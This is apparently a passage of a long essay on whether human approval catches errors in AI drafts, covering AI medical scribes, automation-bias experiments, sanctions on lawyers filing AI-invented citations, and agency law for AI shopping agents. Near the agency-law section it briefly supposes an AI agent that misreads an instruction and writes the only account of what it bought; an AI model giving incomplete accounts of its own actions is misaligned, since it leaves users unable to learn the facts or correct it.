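The scribe's maker also measured physicians' edits to 960 notes. Physicians typically changed 9% of the words, and left 143 notes (14.9%) exactly as the software wrote them. Medical Economics (2026) cites the unedited notes in arguing that doctors are tempted to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. But the physicians had no complaints about 68% of the drafts they assessed, so they would have left far more than 14.9% untouched if they had edited only to fix problems. If serious errors were as common in the 143 unedited notes as in the assessed drafts, about 8 of the unedited notes went into patients' records with a serious error. The number would be zero if the physicians left only good drafts unedited.

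The Davis physicians could count only the errors they noticed. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, avoided this limit by comparing drafts with transcripts. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of the 565 resulting notes. Two of the scribes had written up physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. AI models did most of the checking, and two clinicians later upheld 32 of the 33 findings they reviewed.

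The result depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues had part of the sample reviewed under different standards, the share of notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. They also describe a study in which a scribe vendor checked its AI notes with two methods, one deliberately more sensitive. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the notes, while unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%. Either the clinicians missed most of the errors or the automated reviewer flagged too much.

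Doctors' own notes also contain errors. In another vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite, reviewers found invented information in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits.

These audits of AI scribes count errors in drafts, but to learn what approval achieves, researchers also need to count the errors left in signed notes. The review *For the record* makes this comparison for speech-recognition software, which types what the doctor dictates. Human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of nearly 90%. That is far better than the testers did with dangerous commands. Doctors may find an AI scribe's mistakes harder to spot, though, because it writes sentences that nobody said. With dictation, doctors know what they said, and a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence.

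Surveys suggest that doctors don't read every draft closely. For *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom regularly used AI for clinical documents. These users said they checked an average of 70% of its output line by line, and those who trusted the tools more tended to check less. Nearly two-thirds had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care. If errors are spread evenly, someone who reads 70% of drafts and skips the rest can catch at most 70% of the errors.

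British family doctors seem to vary even more. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of the 141 who used AI scribes said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their documentation. 41% said they corrected nearly all of their documentation, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or less.

### Why people miss errors

Fluent writing may make errors harder to see. In Fox and colleagues' audit, the write-up of an examination that never happened looked like any other. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check, and that explanations from the software don't reliably help and sometimes increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation.

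A draft can also anchor its reader by shaping what they think about. A doctor who reads a paragraph about diet and reflux medicine may consider whether the diet advice is right and never think of pregnancy. In the experiment with invented messages from cancer patients, six doctors' replies became more alike when they worked from AI drafts. This hints at anchoring, but it could also have happened because the drafts were good.

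Doctors' edits are also consistent with anchoring, because most of them rework what is already in the draft. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* reports that doctors mostly delete, condense and reorganise text in scribes' drafts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that they also correct names, doses and details of tests.

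Sorin and Klang (2026) point out that omissions leave nothing on the page to correct. To notice that a note leaves out a patient's weight loss, the doctor has to remember the conversation and compare it with the text. In the email experiment described earlier, people who let the AI write a reply from the incoming message alone often sent one that missed a key point.

Omissions may make up a growing share of the errors in AI drafts. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 study of clinical summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which found invented information in 2 of 100 summaries and omissions in 25. If models improve mainly by inventing less, the share of errors that doctors catch could fall even as fewer errors get through. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain 100 false statements and 100 omissions, and doctors catch 60% of the false statements and 10% of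 the omissions. They catch 70 of the 200 errors, or 35%, and 130 get through. If a better model makes only 20 false statements but still 100 omissions, doctors with the same catch rates catch 22 of the 120 errors, or 18%, and 98 get through.

The effect of repetition is harder to separate from the effect of rare errors. After answering 50 requests, a tester in Anthropic's experiment had probably grown tired of them, but had also seen 50 that were presumably harmless. Either could explain the fall in the catch rate. The difference matters because breaks might help a tired person but won't change the mind of someone who has reasonably concluded that the requests are always safe.

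The rarity of errors can't fully explain why people miss them, though. In the Pakistani trial, half the recommendations in one group were wrong, and so were 12 of the 40 later suggestions in the mammogram experiment. Many participants still followed the wrong advice.

### What planted errors can show

Seeding drafts with known errors avoids some of these problems. The organisation knows what the reviewer should have stopped, so it can calculate a catch rate without anyone arguing afterwards about what counts as an error. That definition made a big difference in Fox and colleagues' audit. Regular seeding may also keep reviewers alert, because they know that some drafts are wrong.

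A reviewer can catch every error in a short test and still miss a substantial share of errors in normal work. Suppose a reviewer catches all 20 seeded errors. If they normally miss a share m of errors, and each catch is independent of the others, the chance of catching all 20 is (1 − m)^20. For m = 14%, this is about 5%. So the test rules out miss rates above about 14% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out 10%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 catches in a row, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

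Even these limits apply only to errors like the seeded ones. For example, planting wrong doses shows only how well doctors catch wrong doses. Inserting an absurd sentence, as Axon's police software does, is easier than removing an important fact so that the draft still reads well. An organisation that seeds only errors that are easy to insert will overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors.

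### A study in a working clinic

A health system could settle much of this by seeding errors into the replies it drafts for real patients. If a doctor approved a seeded draft, software would stop it from being sent and show the doctor the mistake. The errors would have to include both omissions and false statements, ranging from minor to dangerous. Researchers would randomly choose which drafts to alter and when in the day they appeared, to separate the effect of repetition from differences between doctors. They could also give some doctors seeded errors more often than others, to separate the effect of repetition from that of how rare errors are.

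The study would need many drafts, but the number is feasible. The Houston health system mentioned earlier had used AI to help write over 55,000 messages. If it had put an error in one of every 200 drafts, it would have tested its staff on about 275 errors. That is enough to estimate a catch rate near 50% to within about six percentage points, though the estimate would be somewhat less precise after accounting for each doctor reviewing many drafts.

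Seeding shows only how people handle the errors researchers think to plant, so researchers would also have to track real ones. Sorin and Klang propose tracking errors in scribes' notes at each stage, from the visit through the draft and the signed note to the referrals and orders that rely on it. For drafted replies, independent doctors could read the patient's record and compare the original draft with the message that was sent.

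Some doctors in the study should write their replies without an AI draft, because doctors who work from drafts might miss most of the software's mistakes and still send patients fewer errors than doctors who write every reply themselves at the end of a long day.

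## Does being held responsible make people check?

Anthropic's testers had nothing to lose if they approved a dangerous command. People who think a signature is enough can reply that real signers do have something to lose, and that people read more carefully when they will have to answer for the result. Experiments have tested this idea since the 1990s, and court penalties against lawyers offer some evidence from real work.

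### Answering for what?

Much of the early research used a simulated flight. Students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and some had an automated aid that told them when to respond to an event. They knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong. In the experiment described in *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, nobody held the students accountable. On six occasions the aid gave no prompt when an event occurred. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of 100 compared with 84 for students without it.

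Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then added accountability, in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They told different groups of students that they would have to justify their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their speed or their tracking of the target. Students who expected to answer for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors, but those who expected to answer for speed or tracking did not. So a clinic that holds doctors responsible for how many messages they close shouldn't expect them to read drafts more carefully.

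In *Automation Bias*, by contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling professional pilots they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they were told, did check the automation more and make fewer errors. This could mean that feeling responsible makes people check, or that careful pilots tend to feel responsible. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so the experimenter's instruction may have added little. The same may be true of lawyers and doctors, who can already lose their licences.

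*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a later experiment in which 52 students tried to identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors than those with the better one, unless they were held accountable. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, calls the amount of research on accountability and automation surprisingly small.

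Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed psychological research on accountability between people in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that people think more critically if they learn before deciding that they must explain themselves to an audience that is well informed, that cares how they reached the decision, and whose opinion they don't know. People who learn this only after committing themselves tend to defend what they did. If they know what the audience wants, they may just supply it. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, also note that anticipating someone else's preferences can make decisions worse. An ordinary signature often meets few of the conditions for more critical thinking, because nobody asks the signer for an explanation until something has gone wrong.

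### Having to give a reason

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested what happens when people have to explain each decision as they make it. In a data science course at an American university, 196 students wrote short research proposals, and GPT-4.1 gave each student eight suggestions for improvement. Four were sound and four were deliberately flawed. The four flaws were an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of the possible results, and a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

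The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups. One group accepted or rejected each suggestion, another did the same but had to write a brief reason each time, and the third could accept the whole batch at once. A software fault stopped students in the batch group from choosing several individual suggestions, so the main comparison is between the other two groups, counting only the 129 students who finished.

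Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, while students who didn't accepted 65%. Acceptance of sound suggestions was similar, at 86% with reasons and 81% without. So writing reasons made students more selective, not just less likely to accept suggestions. It also seemed to make them less likely to accept all eight suggestions. About 16% of students who wrote reasons did so, compared with 31% of those who only chose and 32% of the batch group, though these differences were only borderline statistically significant.

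The students answered anonymously, so nobody could penalise them for a bad decision. Having to write something probably made them think, even though many of their reasons were thin. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same words, "Not really necessary". Most of the students who rejected the illogical reading of results explained what was wrong with it, but this was not true of any other flawed suggestion.

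Writing reasons also takes time. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was about two minutes without reasons and five minutes with them, a difference of roughly 22 seconds per suggestion. At that rate, the signer with an hour for 200 drafts would need another 73 minutes to write the reasons.

### What courts do to lawyers who don't check

A lawyer's signature certifies a reasonable inquiry, so courts can penalise lawyers who file AI-invented citations without checking them. The penalties vary widely:

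- The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware imposed none on a lawyer who took full responsibility and disclosed the errors quickly.
- A court fined two plaintiffs without a lawyer, a man and his mother, $300 each for three AI-generated citations, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog.
- The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for failing to verify a brief and for not being forthcoming when it asked her to explain.
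- New Mexico's Supreme Court fined a lawyer $5,000, held him in contempt and referred him for discipline, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. His brief contained invented testimony from invented witnesses.
- A federal court in California awarded $25,000 for an opposing lawyer's work on an error-ridden motion and the dispute that followed, as Sawicki (2026), in *Calif. Atty Wins $25K Fee Sanction Over AI Errors*, reports.

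Courts often treat lawyers more leniently if they own up. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for it. Such leniency encourages honesty, which courts need, but it may weaken the incentive to check.

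More signatures don't guarantee more checking either. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers all broke Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated or misrepresented authorities. It released one from further sanctions and penalised the others according to their roles.

Fines of this size alone may not make checking worthwhile. Suppose a lawyer whose time is worth $400 an hour takes five minutes to check each of the 30 cases cited in a brief. Checking then costs $1,000. If there is a 5% chance that the brief contains a false citation and a 50% chance that someone notices it, a $2,500 fine costs the lawyer an average of $62.50 per brief. The total penalty would have to reach $40,000 before checking paid for itself. Lost clients, public embarrassment and professional discipline could easily cost a lawyer that much, so publicity may deter lawyers more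 than the fine does.

### Removing the quotation marks

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a lawyer failed to correct false claims even after his opponents had pointed them out. Richard Rollo represented the plaintiffs in a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. According to *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), an order by Vice Chancellor Lori Will, Rollo filed a brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later, the defendants told the court that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law.

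The next day, Rollo admitted that an AI tool had revised the text and that he hadn't verified the citations, and attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review. He also filed a corrected brief, which removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements. For example, it still cited a 2002 case, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the principle that the financial interests of people who run companies almost always match those of the company. That principle doesn't appear in *Perconti*, which was about the use of company money for personal benefit.

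When the defendants objected again, Rollo replied that the cases were real and supported his arguments. He accused the defendants of seeking a "litigation advantage" and complained that they hadn't discussed the errors with him before telling the judge. Will answered in July that there was nothing to negotiate when a lawyer gives a court false citations. She ordered Rollo and his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, to show why she shouldn't penalise them, and asked Rollo whether he had read the cases himself before filing the correction.

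On 13 November she ordered Rollo to pay $2,500. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* reports that she found he had shown a lack of care but chose not to penalise the firm. Rollo knew more about AI than most lawyers. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, was leading its trial of the tool, and had left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

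One case can't show how often responsibility fails to make people check. But Rollo had signed the brief, knew about the technology, and had a list of specific errors from people with good reason to look for more. His response resembles the defensiveness Lerner and Tetlock describe in people who must explain a decision they have already made. Fear of a penalty can also make people hide their mistakes. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who blamed fabricated quotations on accidentally filing a draft and didn't mention that they came from an AI platform. The Justice Department found that he had intentionally violated his duty of candour.

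Judges have made similar mistakes. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew error-filled orders that their staff had drafted with AI. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity. Both said the drafts had not gone through their office's usual review. Judges don't face fines under Rule 11, but an order carries the judge's name, and lawyers on the losing side have a reason to look for mistakes in it. Wingate responded by making checking a required part of the work, whereas a fine only gives people a reason to do it. He required a second clerk to review each draft and staff to attach printed copies of the cases it cites.

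### Why the count keeps rising

Courts have penalised lawyers for AI-invented citations since 2023, yet the number of known cases is still growing. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list of confirmed and suspected cases in Britain. It reached 76 on 3 September 2026, according to his *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, and 100 on 28 October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

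Other counts use different definitions. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales this year. The Bureau looked only at published judgments but counted other problems besides false citations. In one case, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep.

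The number of briefs caught with false citations can rise even if penalties work, because more people are using AI and courts are better at noticing its mistakes. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in a year, 2% contain a false citation, and courts notice a fifth of those, or 40 briefs. The next year lawyers file 40,000, penalties have halved the error rate to 1%, and courts notice two-fifths of the faulty briefs, or 160. The count has quadrupled, although each brief is half as likely to contain a false citation.

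It is hard to say how much each factor has grown, as the title of Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses, but Proving It Is Another Matter* suggests. Some judges now look for false citations themselves. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight faulty uses of authorities in one motion, then waited to see whether the other side would file false citations too. Journalists and researchers also publicise more cases. The main international database tracks court decisions (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), so it leaves out any false citation that nobody noticed.

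Many of the people responsible may also never have heard of the penalties. A Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) says most of this year's British errors came from people without legal training who represented themselves. If lawyers had become more careful, these errors could hide it. Others may not realise they have anything to check. The same report describes a senior prosecutor who cited a non-existent case, apparently from an AI answer in an internet search.

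### When people decide to check

In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they did it at least some of the time. This is weak evidence of how thoroughly they check, or whether they check the outputs that matter most.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were rushed or the AI had done well before. This fits the argument that signers can judge how much checking is worthwhile. But the researchers also watched 36 people do programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed mistakes that caused a visible failure, but often missed those that didn't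 and remained highly confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Holding these people responsible might have made them check more, but not necessarily in ways that would have revealed the mistakes.

Expecting questions from a client can also make people check. Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026), in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, interviewed 27 people at 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria in 2023. They said drafting with AI was the easy part. Before sending work to a client, they checked it against professional standards and searched for real sources when the AI's references failed. They also kept some tasks away from AI. In small firms, the person using the tool often also has to answer to the client. The study has no comparison group and relies on what people said they did, but it is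 good evidence that some signers work the way supporters of the signature view expect.

### Who gets the blame

The signature view also assumes that blame falls on the people best placed to prevent mistakes. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault for accidents involving AI. Each judged two of four invented cases. In one, an editor gave an AI system an author's unpublished manuscript, which then leaked.

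The mock jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that supplied the AI and the AI itself. Of those who passed a reading check in both cases, 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

Three jurors in the manuscript case had each given the company 40% of the fault, the user 35%, the AI 15% and the victim 10%. One moved the AI's whole share to the company, raising it to 55%. Another divided the AI's share among the other three roughly in proportion to their existing shares, raising the company to 47%, the user to 41% and the victim to 12%. The third cut the company's share to 30% and raised the user's to 45% and the victim's to 25%.

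Jurors blamed the AI in 97 of their judgments, and in 71 of those (73%) some of its share later went to the user or the victim. But this figure includes jurors who only spread the AI's share in proportion. In 26 of 95 judgments (27%), the user or the victim ended up with more than a proportional share. This gives some support to Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, but in most judgments the company took at least its proportional share. Unlike the jurors in this experiment, real jurors hear evidence and discuss it with each other, and none of the four cases tested what happens when someone formally signs an AI's draft.

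Nguyen and colleagues propose letting victims collect full compensation from any careless company or user who contributed to the harm. This would protect victims when the user can't pay and could give AI companies more reason to prevent mistakes.

### Comparing fines with explanations

The evidence is stronger for the Linux kernel's version of the signature view, in which signers must be able to explain their work, than for the simpler version, in which they decide for themselves how to check. The experiments with students suggest that this kind of accountability can help, especially when people must answer for accuracy. There is much less evidence that a name and a possible fine are enough, but there is also no good evidence that they don't work.

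A court system could test this by randomly assigning its courts to three groups. The first would keep its current rules, the second would publicise larger fines, and the third would require lawyers to write a sentence on what each cited case decided and attach the relevant page. Researchers would then check the citations in a random sample of all filings, including those nobody had complained about. Lawyers would need to read the cited cases, because software that only confirms that a case exists would have missed the false account of *Perconti*.

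If 2% of filings now contain a false citation, researchers would need about 2,300 filings per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1%, and more if error rates vary between courts. Courts could leave lawyers to decide how to check if larger fines reduced errors as much as written explanations did, but would have to require some of the checking if only the explanations helped.

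## How much must a person know for approval to bind them?

A court can fine a lawyer for a brief he signed without reading. In some other situations, an approval legally binds people only if they knew what they were approving. Which rule applies depends largely on whether the approval came before or after the act.

Most sign-offs, including the manager's tap approving the refund email, are authorisations because they come before the act. Ratification comes later, when someone approves what another person did on their behalf without permission.

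The law requires a person to know more when approving an act afterwards than when authorising it in advance, even though there is still time to stop a mistake beforehand. The legal scholar Deborah DeMott explains in *Ratification* that a principal can authorise an agent in general terms, without knowing about each deal. To ratify an act afterwards, the principal must consent to that specific act and know all the material facts, meaning those that would matter to a reasonable person deciding whether to adopt it. For example, a shop owner who tells the manager to deal with complaints authorises hundreds of letters that the owner will never see. But to ratify a letter that went beyond the manager's authority, the owner has to know what it promised.

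The law already accepts general permission from principals who know little about individual acts, which helps people who want to approve limits in advance. Conflicts of interest are an exception. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a human assistant sent to buy shoes couldn't take a commission from the shoe shop unless the employer agreed, either for that purchase or for purchases of that kind. The assistant would first have to disclose any facts that would reasonably affect the employer's decision.

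### What ratification requires

The Restatement (Third) of Agency is a summary of American agency law. It isn't legislation, but courts often rely on it. Sections 4.01 to 4.08 set the conditions for ratification, including these:

- the principal may assent in words or by conduct, such as keeping the benefit of the act
- the principal must know the material facts or knowingly take the risk of not knowing them
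- the principal must adopt the whole transaction or none of it
- the principal must ratify before a change of circumstances makes this unfair to the other party

Keeping a benefit doesn't always show assent. In *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case that DeMott discusses, a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and took the money. The client then recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates clients of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The court refused to find ratification without more facts, because nothing the client signed to get the money mentioned adopting the settlement.

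Silence is harder to interpret. In DeMott's account, saying nothing after learning of an unauthorised deal does not in itself amount to agreement, but past dealings might reasonably lead the other party to take it as agreement. In *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, Daniel Harris concludes from fifteen Supreme Court cases that a principal who knows the material facts can become bound by approving the act, trying to take advantage of it, or waiting too long to object.

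The rule against partial adoption protects the other party. Suppose the manager promises the sofa refund if the customer orders a £2,000 dining table. The owner can't accept the table order and reject the refund, because the customer never agreed to that deal.

Time limits protect the other party too, because the power to ratify works like a free option. Suppose a human agent who may spend up to $1,000 on two concert tickets pays $1,200, and a month later the tickets are equally likely to be worth $1,500 or $900. A principal who can wait until then will ratify if the price has risen, gaining $300, and refuse if it has fallen, losing nothing. Waiting is worth $150 on average, at the seller's expense. Under the Restatement, the principal can no longer ratify once the seller withdraws from the deal or events make ratification unfair to the seller. German law lets the seller demand an answer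 and treats two weeks of silence after that as a refusal.

### Choosing not to find out

The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* (2025), a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western United States, states a strict knowledge requirement. The principal must make "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the acts, with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". Few people know that much about what they approve. Read literally, the instruction would also let principals avoid being bound by choosing not to learn the facts.

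Under the Restatement, a principal who knows facts that would lead a reasonable person to investigate, but ratifies without investigating, takes the risk of what they don't know. In one illustration, an agent acquires a chandelier without authority. The principal knows that it came out of an old building but approves the deal without inspecting it. If the chandelier then needs expensive rewiring, the principal must pay for it.

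Judge Sandra Ikuta (2018) applied this test in *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc*, a case about an unwanted text message offering a loan of up to $5,000. AC Referral had sent the message to find customers for Click Media, a marketing company. Their contract allowed text messages and required AC Referral to obey the law on them. Flemming Kristensen, who received the message, argued that Click Media had ratified AC Referral's illegal texts by accepting the benefits without looking into its methods. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because marketing texts are so common that knowing its agent could use them gave Click Media no reason to suspect anything illegal.

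By analogy, knowing in general that AI makes mistakes may not be enough to make someone bear the risk of a particular hidden mistake. This argument weakens the more often a tool makes mistakes. A clinic that had read the audit finding errors in almost a third of AI scribes' notes would struggle to claim it had no reason to check the notes.

A specific warning sign gives an approver more reason to ask questions than a total does. If a furniture shop owner approves a monthly total of £2,300 for customer credits, it could easily include one excessive credit that the owner doesn't notice. But if the accounts list a £900 credit for a sofa that arrived three weeks late, and shop policy allows only a partial credit, the owner has a good reason to ask about it. Some laws, such as the California Civil Code's *Section 2314 Ratification rescinded*, also let a person undo a ratification made with imperfect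 knowledge of the material facts.

The sofa customer may not need the owner to ratify anything. An agent has apparent authority if the other party reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. An owner who appoints a manager and gives them the shop's email account has probably led customers to believe that the manager can promise refunds. In that case, the promise binds the shop even if the owner never hears about it.

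### Can anyone ratify what software did?

These rules apply to the shop owner because the manager is a person. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the agent agrees to act for the principal and under the principal's control. Software isn't a legal person and can't agree to this.

*Kristensen* shows why this matters for ratification. Kristensen had also sued three lenders that sought customers through a chain of marketing companies. The court held that people can ratify only the acts of someone who was their agent or claimed to be. AC Referral had never heard of the lenders, so the lenders couldn't have ratified its texts. The case concerned dealings between companies, and the court didn't consider whether software that is identified as buying for a named user could count as claiming to be an agent. But if only persons can be agents, a user who discovers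 an AI's unauthorised purchase can't ratify it.

A court could avoid this problem by treating the company that supplies the software as the agent, since a company is a legal person. It would then have to decide whether the company had agreed to act for the user. Or the court could treat the software as the user's tool, so that whatever it does counts as the user's own act from the beginning. The user then has nothing to ratify, but also loses the protection of the knowledge requirement.

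Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat agency law as a specification of harms for engineers to prevent, and argue against applying it to AI agents directly. For example, developers can restrict what an agent does through the interfaces that connect it to other systems, and train models to put the user's interests first. Developers can also make agents explain their actions, so that users know when and how to prevent or reverse them.

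In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) also uses agency law to identify problems, such as agents that know more than the people they act for. But he doubts that the usual ways an employer controls a human agent, such as paying, watching or suing them, will work on software that acts at enormous speed and makes decisions nobody can interpret. He therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure.

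Both proposals affect what users know. If an agent misreads an instruction and also writes the only account of what it bought, the user may never learn the material facts. A receipt straight from the merchant would be better evidence.

Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive who honoured the wrong prices his software had quoted to customers. He ratified the software's mistakes in the everyday sense, but legally he may only have kept promises that already bound his company. They also cite Air Canada, which was liable for what its customer-service chatbot told a passenger, although the airline didn't want to offer the price the chatbot had promised.

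### Signing without reading

Knowledge matters much less in contract law, where a signature generally binds the signer whether or not they read the contract. Lawyers call this the duty to read. Nobody can be sued for failing to read a contract, but not having read it is no excuse.

Courts apply the same idea to clicks. In *Beckett v. Bitcoin Depot* (February 2026), the victim of a cryptocurrency scam had clicked to accept the terms on a Bitcoin cash machine before making the payments. The law firm Proskauer reports that a federal court in Indiana held the victim to those terms, which sent the dispute to arbitration. The court didn't decide who should bear the loss.

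The duty to read has limits. Fraud can undo a contract, courts can refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms, and a company can't rely on terms that it never gave the customer a reasonable chance to see.

AI agents make the doctrine harder to apply because the user may never see the terms. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* points out that permission to buy something differs from assent to particular terms. Someone who tells an agent to book a flight has authorised a purchase, but may not have thought about the airline's cancellation rules. *Artificial acceptance*, by the British law firm Cripps, argues that the terms still bind the user if they are lawful and the seller took reasonable steps to disclose them. It argues that this is fair because merchants can't tell whether a customer is using AI. That reason will weaken as agents begin to identify themselves. Version 0.1 of AP2, for example, required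 software to tell the card issuer or payment network that an agent had taken part.

### Which rule covers a click on "approve"

The two doctrines require different knowledge mainly because of what the other party relies on. When a shopper signs for a basket, the merchant packs the shoes because of that signature. The merchant can't see whether the shopper looked at the screen, and could hardly do business if it had to test what every customer knew. A person who ratifies did nothing beforehand to make the merchant think the agent had authority, or apparent authority would already bind them. They are bound only because they later chose the deal, and they can't really choose it without knowing what it is.

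Signers also usually have the document in front of them, whereas principals often learn about an unauthorised act from the agent who committed it, and that agent may have reasons to leave things out.

The two rules are more alike in some cases. A person who leads a merchant to believe that they have ratified a purchase may be unable to deny the ratification if the merchant relies on it and would lose out. The chandelier rule also resembles the duty to read, since both hold people to the consequences of deciding not to look. In contract law, that decision is inferred from the signature alone, whereas agency law requires some warning sign.

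Clicking "approve" before a purchase resembles signing a contract, so it binds the buyer even if they haven't read what they approved. But if a human travel agent books a non-refundable hotel room without permission and then sends the customer a link marked "approve", clicking it would be ratification. It would bind the customer only if they knew the price and the cancellation terms, or at least had a reason to ask about them.

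Evidence that people rarely catch errors is an argument against applying the duty to read to AI agents. A shopper may overlook the blue pair because another company designed a confusing consent screen, yet the shopper who signed bears the loss. The merchant can reply that it didn't design the screen either, and that the shopper chose the agent. That justifies protecting the merchant, but it doesn't explain why the company that designed the screen should pay nothing.

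### Electronic agents in American law

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a US model statute from 1999, includes rules for contracts made by machines. It applies in 49 of the 50 states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. The Act calls a program that can act without a person reviewing each step an "electronic agent", but treats the program as a tool and attributes its actions to the person who uses it.

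Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. A purchase can therefore bind a shopper who knows nothing about it, though the shopper may still have a defence under other law, such as the law of mistake.

Section 10 offers some relief for errors, but its wording doesn't usually let people avoid purchases made by their own shopping agents. In the Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, which enacts section 10, the right covers only mistakes that a person makes while "dealing with the electronic agent of another person". The Future of Privacy Forum interprets section 10 more broadly, as letting people avoid their shopping agents' purchases if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error.

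A shopper buying shoes types 10 instead of 1 on a merchant's automated order page, which gives no chance to correct the number. The shopper can avoid the order if they promptly tell the merchant on learning of the error, take reasonable steps to return the shoes, and haven't used them. This rule doesn't apply if the shopper's own software agent picks the wrong colour, because it covers only errors that a person makes in dealing with someone else's agent. The Act's drafters expected other rules, mainly the general law of mistake, to deal with errors made by the program.

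The Forum's interpretation is more plausible when a retailer supplies the agent. For example, Amazon's "Buy For Me" feature orders goods from other shops. A shopper who accidentally asks it for ten pairs is arguably dealing with another person's electronic agent. The Forum is also right that companies have good reason to add confirmation screens, and that their terms can't take away the rights section 10 gives.

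Another part of section 10 could help more. If two parties agree to use a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. This might apply if a merchant agreed to check purchases against signed limits but skipped the check. However, section 10 covers only errors that occur in a transmission between the parties, and a court might decide that an agent's bad choice of shoes isn't such an error.

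Under the general law of mistake, a person who alone was mistaken can usually escape a contract only if the other party caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. Even then, they can't escape if they had accepted the risk of the mistake.

### A 2026 ruling on who is acting

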